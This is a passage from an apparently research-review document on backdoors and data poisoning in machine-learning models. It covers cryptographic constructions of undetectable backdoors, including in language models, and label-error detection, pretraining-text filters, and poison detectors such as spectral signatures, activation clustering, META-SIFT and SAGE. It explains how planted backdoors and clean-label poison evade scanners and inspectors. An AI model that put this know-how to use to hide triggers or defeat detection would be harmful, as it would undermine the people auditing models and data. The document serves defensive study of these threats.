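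One remedy is to compare the trigger with the features that separate the two classes. A beak helps to distinguish a junco from a hummingbird, so a beak trigger counts as natural. A purple polygon that turns one road sign into another is probably planted. This comparison removed 78% to 100% of one leading scanner's false alarms, but it also made the scanner miss up to 30% more planted backdoors. The method relies on the assumption that planted triggers differ from the features that separate classes.

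Whether these are false alarms depends on what the scanner is for. An outsider could exploit the word "tomatoes" as easily as a planted trigger, so flagging the review model is correct if the scanner is meant to find vulnerabilities, but a mistake if it is meant to find sabotage. The difference affects what a developer should do next. Liu and colleagues would not use a sabotaged model at all, but would tolerate a natural backdoor or try to improve the dataset behind it. A developer who mistook a natural backdoor for a planted one might also blacklist an honest supplier of data. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost no papers on defences report how often the defence flags clean models, so it is hard to know how common such mistakes are.

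Planted backdoors seem easier to find and remove. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) changed the training procedure to suppress both kinds, and report that the success rate of attacks fell by a factor of about 55 for planted backdoors but only 1.75 for natural ones. These are among the few direct comparisons between a deliberate fault and its accidental counterpart. However, researchers had designed the scanners for planted triggers, and Tao and colleagues found the other 250 or more natural backdoors once they designed detectors for them. The gap may therefore be due as much to researchers' focus on planted backdoors as to any difference between the two kinds.

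### Backdoors with a cryptographic guarantee

The defender in the hat example lacks information. Cryptographers have shown that even a defender with the complete model and its training data can fail to detect a backdoor, for lack of computing power.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval. In one version, it uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The firm adds a component to the model that changes the decision if the fine details of an application contain a valid signature. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, it has no practical way to find even one application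 on which the altered model differs from the original.

A bank that can inspect the model's weights might notice such a component. For this case, the researchers construct backdoors for two simple training methods, each using a single layer of random features. The firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers assume is intractable, either one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or one about finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

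In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the result to neural networks in general. They assume that even honest developers scramble their finished networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works without changing what it does. For language models, the backdoor also requires a way to hide a signal in ordinary-looking text. The researchers call these constructions "purely theoretical".

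*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for a class of deep networks without obfuscation. The backdoor lets the key's owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. The paper also identifies a weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022, where someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the key's owner.

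| Models covered | What the defender can examine | What the attacker controls | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | The finished model | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Two methods with one layer of random features | Weights and training data | Random numbers used in training | Certain lattice or hidden-cluster problems are hard |
| Any network whose developer obfuscates it | Weights | The model before obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
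| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions | Weights | Random numbers for the first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop outsiders from using it |

In each case the attacker controls the model or its training, whereas someone who posts text on the web controls neither. Where the attacker changes only the random numbers, the training data is clean, so even a perfect filter for poisoned data would find nothing. These results are a reason to worry about who trains a model, but they do not transfer directly to poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", given the success of spectral methods. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no poisoning attack comes with a formal guarantee of undetectability, though an attack without one may still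 go undetected.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use only the labels of poisoned examples to plant a secret rule that allows endless new triggers but is too hard for a defender to learn. The model has to learn the rule from those examples during training. A defender with equally many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, could run the same training and learn the rule too.

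Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both groups of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

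The defender in this proof already has examples that set off the backdoor, but a developer screening a corpus before training has none. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, the defender found examples by searching the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked well for rules that required up to about eight phrases to appear together, but the defender had to know what output the attacker wanted.

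### What formal defences restore

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when the finished model receives it as an input. The attacker may change the model in any way that alters its answers on at most a small share ε of inputs. The trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

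To check a suspicious input, the defender collects the model's answers on a sample of ordinary inputs and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious one. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer. This works when ε, the fraction of answers altered, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of models is. If d is 100 and the attacker has altered one answer in a million, the proof gives an error rate of about 0.15%. If the attacker has altered one in a thousand, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

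Any efficiently learnable class of models therefore has an efficient defence. For decision trees, defence can even be easier than learning, since the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually long branch. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence covers all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks are so complex that the positive results may not help much in defending them.

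In the framework of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), a backdoor attack is possible only if the class of models has spare capacity to memorise wrong labels on unusual inputs while still labelling ordinary ones correctly. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, which fits the near-constant numbers that Souly and colleagues found in language models.

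A defender can again detect the poisoning if they know which changes to an input should not affect the correct answer. Imagine that an attacker adds an invisible mark to spam messages and labels them "not spam". The defender trains a filter that must give the same answer with or without any such mark. The marked messages now conflict with similar unmarked ones labelled "spam". If there is enough poison, the filter's training error stays high and the defender rejects the dataset. Otherwise, the trained filter resists the backdoor. Honest labelling mistakes could cause the same conflict, so a high error alone would not show that there had been an attack.

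*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Suppose a program adds and subtracts within a fixed range, wrapping around at the end, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and taking the most common result over many choices of u makes a mistake very unlikely. The user never has to ask for x + y directly, which might be the question the attacker has tampered with.

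This method corrects ordinary bugs as readily as backdoors, but it depends on the structure of the true answers. It has been proven to work when they nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, but nobody has such a formula for what a chatbot should say.

The impossibility results rule out a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data, but they don't establish how hard it is to evade one whose assumptions suit the data. A natural-looking trigger also has drawbacks for the attacker. Correctly labeled photographs of dogs in hats would weaken the link between hats and cats, and ordinary users would sometimes set off the backdoor by accident. A secret string of characters avoids both problems but looks much less natural. The indistinguishability argument also doesn't show that poison is harder to catch than honest error, because a mistake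 that many pages share is as much a feature of the data as a planted falsehood.

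## How well ordinary errors and low-quality text are found

A person who mislabels a photograph by accident does not try to hide the mistake, and the other photographs in the collection usually contradict the wrong label. Software for finding label errors relies on that contradiction, so its success depends on how much of the data still supports the right answer. That amount varies widely between kinds of honest error.

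### Two ways to find a wrong label

A classifier gives every possible label a probability. Its loss on a training example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label recorded in the dataset. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 2% gives a loss of about 3.9. The small-loss rule treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled and flags those with a high loss. Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, explain that neural networks learn easy patterns first, and that correctly labelled examples fit those patterns better. With enough training, a network also memorises the wrong labels, and their loss falls too. Some methods therefore average the loss over all of training instead of using only the final value.

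*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with the predictions of a model trained without that example.

1. Divide the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, take all the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
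3. Count an example as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class.
4. Treat the example as a suspected error if the chosen class differs from the recorded label.

In one example from the paper, the threshold is 60% for foxes and 80% for dogs, so a picture labelled "fox" counts as a mislabelled dog if the model gives it a 90% probability of being a dog. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class, because that class gets a higher threshold. The method leaves out pictures that reach no threshold.

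The table shows how the counts might look for an invented collection of 1,000 pictures.

| Recorded label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Dog | 15 | 585 | 200 | 800 |

Of the 160 "fox" pictures that the method could count, a quarter look like dogs. If the same share applies to all 200 "fox" pictures, an estimated 50 are mislabeled. The same calculation for the "dog" pictures gives 20 errors, so about 7% of all the labels are probably wrong. The developer can flag the 55 pictures in the two mismatched cells, or the 70 pictures whose recorded labels score lowest compared with the alternatives.

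The theory behind this assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so a blurred photo of a dog would be no more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one. Northcutt and colleagues consider this reasonable for many datasets, but people make more mistakes on difficult pictures.

### What an audit of famous datasets found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten datasets that researchers commonly use to measure accuracy. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, and it counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, but the share varied widely between datasets.

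| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |

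Many false alarms were unusual but correct examples, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, or an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) also found that the false alarms in handwriting data were valid samples that were hard to read. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid most of them cut the detection rate below 30%.

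Precision does not measure how many errors the software missed. To estimate that, experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures, spending about a minute on each. They found label problems in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the others. Since the software had flagged only 11% of the collection, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. By the same figures, the software had caught only about 24% of the errors. This rate is low partly because the experts also counted pictures that deserved two labels. If we count only pictures where the software's suggested label was clearly right, the detection rate rises to about 40%.

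Software may also flag different labels from those people consider wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the label errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not match those that people recognise.

### Injected errors and real ones

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the easiest way to ensure that is to introduce the errors deliberately. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) did this in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*. They changed between 10% and 70% of the training labels in two collections of satellite and aerial images whose labels had been carefully checked. They then tested confident learning and two other detectors. One looks for examples whose internal representations in the network differ from those of other examples with the same label. The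 other takes the network's score for the recorded label, subtracts the highest score for any other label, and tracks the result during training.

Precision and detection rates both ranged from 0.4 to 1. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels, at most 1.76% of those left after filtering were wrong, so the filters had removed at least 82% of the wrong labels. When they corrupted 30%, at most 11.28% of those left were wrong, so the filters had removed at least 62% of the wrong labels. Confident learning had the lowest detection rate in 23 of the 24 settings, although it was often the best at estimating how many labels were wrong overall.

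These results are good, but the researchers injected all of this noise, and people make mistakes differently. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, by Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), tests many detectors on both injected and real errors. Each detector flags exactly as many items as there are errors, so every missed error also means one false alarm. In the table, "one-way" flips give all the mislabeled items in a class the same wrong label.

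| Dataset | Type of error | Labels that are wrong | Errors missed by small-loss rule | Errors missed by best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Injected, random | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Injected, one-way | 20% | 13.3% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Injected, random | 20% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Injected, one-way | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | Real | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
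| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | Real | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M | Real | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | Real | 19% | 43.8% | 33.1% |

The best methods miss between 5% and 18% of the injected errors and between 13% and 33% of the real ones. This comparison is rough because the datasets and error rates differ, and a high error rate makes errors easier to find. If 40% of the labels are wrong, flagging 40% of the items at random would find 40% of the errors. The fairest comparison is probably on CIFAR-10, where the best methods miss 7% of random label flips and 23% of the errors in the combined human labels for the same pictures. Some of that gap is due to the lower error rate in the human labels.

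Among honest label errors, the diffuse ones are the easiest to find, although Premise 1 implies that honest errors are hard to catch because they are diffuse. A detector can find them even when they don't resemble one another, because it can compare them with thousands of correct examples.

### When the model learns the error as the rule

Filtering worked worst for Kröber and colleagues when label errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. When they corrupted 70% of one dataset's labels this way, filtering no longer reduced the share of wrong labels. Their explanation is that a model can't learn which label is right when a wrong one is just as common. Suppose that half of the pasture images in a satellite dataset with ten classes are mislabeled. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, "pasture" is still nine times as common on these images as any single wrong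 label, so a model will learn to predict pasture and will disagree with the errors. If all the wrong labels are "herbaceous vegetation", the two labels are equally common, and the model has no basis for predicting one over the other.

Concentrating errors in one direction hurts detection less if the detector compares the probability of the recorded label with that of the most likely alternative. The small-loss rule uses only the first probability, so it can't distinguish a picture the model is generally unsure about from one that clearly belongs to a particular other class. Pickler and colleagues found that methods using the comparison cut the share of missed one-way errors in CIFAR-100 from about half to less than a fifth. In CIFAR-10, where the model has far more pictures of each class to learn from, the best methods found one-way errors slightly more easily than random ones. A consistent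 pattern of errors therefore prevents detection only if there are also too few correct labels, or the classes are too similar, for the model to learn the difference.

Real mistakes often meet those conditions because people confuse things that look alike. Ortego and colleagues simulated this by swapping labels more often between easily confused classes, and found that the losses of correct and incorrect examples overlapped much more than under random flips. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the overall share of wrong labels. Its developers calibrated it on random flips, but people mix up particular pairs, such as cats and dogs, so it underestimated real errors when about 40% of the labels were wrong.

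Large models seem especially prone to learning such confusions. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last place to first. The models had not trained on these pictures, so NASNet could not have memorised the mistakes. It had apparently learned the annotators' habits well enough to predict their mistakes. A detector built on such a model would miss many wrong labels.

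Mistakes can also depend on who does the labelling. Dawson and Polikar's labeller-tracking method trains a separate model on each person's work, then uses it to predict how that person would have labelled everyone else's items. Comparing the predictions can expose one person's bad habit but not a habit they all share, and shared habits are common when people follow the same instructions or software applies the same rule. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes errors from automatic labelling rules as closer to real label noise than the random flips researchers usually inject.

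The design of a form can lead many people to make the same error. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked at least 11 people to classify each object in four collections of photographs, using a form that suggested a class for each object. In a check on kitchen objects, people who saw the suggestion chose that class 16.8 percentage points more often, on average, than people who didn't. Asking more people wouldn't have removed this bias, and the researchers needed a separate group without suggestions to measure it. They found no such effect for street scenes in another collection.

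Their study mainly examined missing labels. An object-detection dataset should have a box around every car or cup, but annotators overlook small and partly hidden objects. Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Some of the increase in KITTI came from areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. Under the researchers' broader definition of an error, COCO had 16,219 missing boxes and only 254 boxes with the wrong class.

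Penquitt and colleagues then tested whether software could find these real errors. The best method simply takes the objects that a detection model is most confident about and flags those without a matching label. It found 44% to 62% of the errors, with a precision of 28% to 57%. Three more elaborate methods did worse on all four datasets, although they had performed well on artificial errors. Omissions are difficult to find because there is no label to compare with a prediction. A model trained on incomplete labels may also learn not to detect the small objects that the annotators ignored.

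### How developers filter web text

Most pretraining text has no labels, so developers can't find errors by looking for mislabeled documents. Instead, they usually remove whole documents that look unsuitable. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025) describes the common rules for doing this, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the classifiers that now supplement or replace those rules. The main steps are as follows, though their order varies.

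1. Simple rules remove text with too many symbols, strange punctuation or sentence lengths, leftover web code, or words from a list of unwanted terms.
2. A language check discards documents that are not in a language the developer wants.
3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
4. A quality classifier scores what is left, and the developer keeps the documents with the highest scores.

The first three steps target defects that are visible on a page or when pages are compared. For example, a page of broken menus has the wrong proportion of symbols, which can be detected without understanding the text. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Deduplication may reduce how often a false page appears, but it does the same for true pages, and it doesn't detect one false claim written in fifty different ways.

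A quality classifier scores text by its similarity to examples the developer chose as good. In the general method, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the developer trains a classifier to tell a small curated collection from ordinary web text, then keeps the share of web documents that most resemble the collection. For *GneissWeb* (2025), a dataset for language models, the developers used two such classifiers. One was trained on questions and instructions with answers, together with popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other was trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as highly educational.

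FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web text, relies on ratings of this kind. A large language model follows written criteria to rate the educational value of a sample of pages on a scale from 0 to 5. A much smaller model then learns to predict the ratings, because running the large one on the whole web would cost too much. The small model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3 or 4.

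Errors can enter at both stages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 documents by the same criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the large model's. That gap is probably larger than usual, because the researchers picked documents on which the small classifier behaved inconsistently. They also found that the classifier's scores reflect a document's style as well as its content.

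### False statements and unusual text

A filter of this kind could in principle penalise falsehood. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives quality criteria that include factual accuracy and put misinformation in the lowest band, alongside spam and advertising. A large model applied these criteria to a sample of documents, and the developers trained a small classifier on the results. They judged the classifier by how well language models trained on the filtered text answered benchmark questions. Those models scored 51.3%, while models trained on text filtered by the best alternative classifier scored 53.8%. This standard test doesn't measure how many false pages the filter removed, because a false page lowers the score only if it affects the answer to one of the questions.

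The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that filters select text for its form, subject and usefulness on benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much false text they remove. They probably remove little, apart from crude misinformation that also looks like spam. A well-organised page with an outdated population figure resembles a good page in almost every respect. The large model can mark it down only if it has learned the right figure, and the small classifier would have to learn that figure from a score for the whole page. Because the classifier scores documents rather than sentences, a false sentence on a good page is likely to stay in the corpus, whether it is an honest mistake or an injected comment.

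Filters also remove good text that looks unusual. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* cites earlier work that found quality classifiers may discard good writing in dialects, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups. If the curated examples come from encyclopaedias and textbooks, a clear explanation in Scots or African American English will resemble them less than a dull one in standard English. Flagging the aeroplane photographed from its cockpit is the same kind of mistake, but nobody is likely to review the text filter's decision.

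Even a modest difference in how much of each kind of text a filter keeps can greatly change the mix. Suppose dialect writing makes up 0.5% of a corpus, and a strict filter keeps 2% of it but 10% of other text. Dialect's share of the filtered corpus falls to about 0.1%. A looser filter would keep more dialect, but also more spam and boilerplate.

A document's subject also affects its quality score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, and filtering at the usual thresholds left some areas heavily over-represented. An educational filter can be expected to score science highly, and this may suit a model meant to pass exams, but it is a drawback for a model that people will use for subjects the filter scores too low.

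### From the easiest honest defects to the hardest

The table ranks honest defects by how easily software finds them. The detection rates come from different datasets, so the order of the middle rows is approximate. The positions of badly formed text and false statements are based on how filters work, because the studies above give no detection rates for them.

| Defect | How well software finds it |
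|---|---|
| Badly formed text, unwanted languages and copies | Simple rules look for these directly |
| Wrong labels scattered at random | The best methods find 91% to 93% when a fifth of the labels are wrong |
| Wrong labels that all go to one other class | The best methods find 82% to 95% at the same error rate |
| Real labelling mistakes | The best methods find 67% to 87% in benchmarks; confident learning found perhaps 24% to 40% in ImageNet |
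| Missing labels | The best method finds 44% to 62%, with many false alarms |
| An isolated false statement in well-written text | Quality filters are unlikely to notice it, but other pages may contradict it |
| A false statement that many well-written pages repeat | The corpus supports it, so a check needs an outside source |

Slanted text made up of true sentences would probably rank below all of these, since even a perfect fact-checker would approve each sentence.

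## How well poison is found in labelled datasets

Label errors, whether accidental or deliberate, are easiest to find when they conflict with the rest of the data. But some poison alters only the picture and leaves the label correct. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested professional inspectors on both kinds of poison in *META-SIFT*. Their study is the closest available to a direct comparison between deliberate and honest faults.

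### What human inspectors notice

The researchers built 16 sets of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of the pictures in each, using a different attack for every set. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set, so each inspector saw only one. The inspectors looked at each picture with its label and judged whether the picture was clean and correctly labelled.

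| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Picture and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Picture only (clean-label) | 5 | Over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. If that rate held in every set, they would flag about 92 poisons and 82 clean pictures in a set with flipped labels, a precision of 53%. In a set where the attacker had changed only the pictures, they would find fewer than 14 of the 100 poisons and still flag 82 clean pictures. Flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would find 10 poisons.

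Premise 3, that poison looks wrong to a reader, therefore held on average for the attacks that changed labels. It failed for the clean-label attacks, which kept the labels and made small changes to the pixels, so a poisoned picture of a dog still looked like a dog.

None of the 16 sets was built to include honest mistakes. Flipped labels are the nearest substitute, because a picture of a frog labelled "ship" is the same record whether a saboteur or a tired annotator mislabelled it. If flipped labels are treated as honest errors, people catch more than nine in ten honest label errors and hardly any of the subtlest poison, which contradicts the intuition that poison is easier to catch.

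Flipped labels are probably easier to catch than honest mistakes, though, because Zeng and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, and many were absurd. A real annotator is more likely to call a cat a dog, especially in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and an inspector may then make the same mistake. Flipped labels also resemble only one kind of unreliable data. Another is a biased selection of accurate records, which nobody can spot by examining one record at a time.

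Missed poison can also do much more harm than missed label errors, even at a similar miss rate. If inspectors miss a tenth of scattered label errors, the correct labels will usually outweigh them. But Zeng and colleagues point out that some attacks that change both picture and label have succeeded with only 0.01% of the data poisoned, so missing a tenth of the poison might leave enough for an attack to work.

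### Two detectors that use a trained model

Software can measure differences that people can't see. Two standard methods from 2018 begin by training a model on the suspect data. The model turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its final layer uses those numbers to choose a label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains why poison might stand out in these representations. The model gives a genuine example the target label because it has found features of the target class, whereas it gives a poisoned example with a changed label the target label because it has found features of another class together with the trigger.

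The first method, spectral signatures, removes examples that lie far out in one direction. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies it to computer code, sets out the procedure. In outline:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, average the representations of all the examples that carry it.
3. Subtract this average from each representation, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
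4. Score each example by its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

This applies the variance argument from robust statistics to one class at a time. If an attacker adds 250 pictures to one class in a dataset with ten classes of 5,000, those pictures make up 0.5% of the dataset but 4.8% of that class.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that its method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on inputs with the trigger was within one percentage point of that of a model trained on clean data. The paper argues that to avoid detection, an attacker would have to prevent training from producing the signature at all.

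Activation clustering divides the examples into groups instead:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each example.
2. Take the examples with one label and compress their activations into fewer dimensions, because clustering works poorly when there are very many.
3. Split the examples into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its group.
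4. Decide whether one of the groups is poison, for example because it is much smaller or because the two groups are well separated.

The last step is difficult because, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, k-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison. Clean pictures of dogs, for example, might divide into puppies and adults. The overview adds that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. Tao and colleagues measured the separation between groups in sets with and without examples of natural backdoors. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets that contained backdoor examples.

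### When detectors do worse than chance

Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic methods, including one derived from spectral signatures, on a slightly different task. Each method had to choose the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that seemed most likely to be clean, 100 from each class. The table gives the share of the 100 pictures chosen from the attacked class that were clean.

| Attack | Random choice | Spectral method | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
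|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | 83.3% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| BadNets (picture and label changed) | 66.7% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| Narcissus (picture changed) | 90.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs (picture changed) | 90.0% | 87.0% | 92.4% | 72.7% |

No method beat random choice against all four attacks. The 0% came from a method that reconstructs a typical example of the class from the trained model and chooses the pictures closest to it. Narcissus alters pictures to push a model strongly towards the target class, so the poisoned pictures probably looked more typical than the genuine ones.

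Another of the five methods treats a low loss early in training as suspicious, because models often learn backdoor examples unusually fast. This is the opposite of the small-loss rule for finding honest errors. When Zeng and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, the set the method chose as clean had 4.5 times as many wrong labels as a random selection, so about 90% of its labels were wrong. A filter designed for backdoors can thus make honest label errors much more common in the data it keeps.

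The task matters because many other poison detectors need a small set of examples known to be clean. One detector, which examines frequency patterns in pictures, found 99.95% of the poison when all 100 of its trusted pictures were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from a trained model also relies on trusted pictures. When eight of its 1,000 were poisoned, the attack's success rate after treatment rose from 13% to 82%.

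Honest-looking errors did less damage in a similar test. Zeng and colleagues put 20 mislabelled pictures among the 100 trusted ones used by a method for training despite label noise. The resulting model's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still well above the 70% reached without the method. These methods do different jobs, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a trusted set must be much purer to be useful against poison than against scattered errors.

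Human inspection is unlikely to supply such a set. At the rates in the human study, a trusted set of 100 pictures that inspectors had approved would contain about one poisoned picture (1.3%) if the attacker had changed both pictures and labels. It would contain nine or ten if the attacker had changed only the pictures.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, also called META-SIFT, assumes that a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It looks for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. Testing every split would take far too long, so the method gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It then repeats the process, averages the weights over randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies, and selects the pictures with the highest weights.

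In the main tests, which covered up to 12 attacks on each of four image collections, the 1,000 pictures the method selected never included any poison. It still worked on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the affected data was poisoned, but not at 50%. It can confidently identify only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough to supply other detectors with trusted examples but too little to train a good model.

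Selecting a few clean pictures is also much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used META-SIFT as a filter by discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked of 50,000 pictures. This removed on average at most 105 of the 500 poisons, or 21%. Removing 1,000 pictures at random would have caught about 10.

### Starting from two confirmed poisons

SAGE begins with 22 pictures that an expert has checked: two confirmed poisons and 20 clean pictures, two from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar every other picture is to those 22. Each picture's score is a weighted average in which the poisons count as 1, the clean pictures count as 0, and more similar pictures carry more weight. If the two poisons account for 60% of the weight, the score is 0.6. SAGE removes any picture that scores 0.5 or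 higher.

Han and colleagues tested the method against three clean-label attacks, each at three strengths. These attacks make small changes to pictures but leave the labels correct, and inspectors mostly miss this kind of poison. In every case, the method found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which about half to two thirds were poisoned.

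The result supports premise 1, because two poisons could lead to the other 480 only if they had something in common. All the poisons belong to one class, which explains part of the resemblance, but that alone would not separate them from the thousands of clean pictures in the same class. By contrast, finding one typing error seldom helps a developer find the next. A systematic mistake may be more like poison, since one page with an outdated figure can lead to others that copied it.

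Finding the initial poisons could take a lot of work. Because poison made up 1% of the data, an expert who never made a mistake would have to check about 200 randomly chosen pictures to find two. An inspector as accurate as the people in the human study would need to check more than 1,400 and would raise about 130 false alarms. Han and colleagues assumed that forensic experts can verify examples more carefully than those people did, and did not test what happens if a poisoned picture ends up among those marked clean.

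SAGE was less effective in some other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisons. Against four clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, it lowered the attacks' success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. Activation clustering nearly eliminated one of those backdoors but left the other three working at least 89% of the time.

### Treating poison as a labelling error

A poisoned example with a changed label often disagrees with similar examples, just as an honest labelling error does. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used this disagreement to filter about 85,500 one-second recordings of spoken commands. The simulated attacker had added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left".

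The filter first learns to represent the recordings without using their labels, so the false labels can't influence which recordings it treats as similar. It then sorts them into 1,000 groups and discards every recording whose label differs from the most common one in its group. The researchers then refined the representation with the remaining recordings and used it for a second round of sorting.

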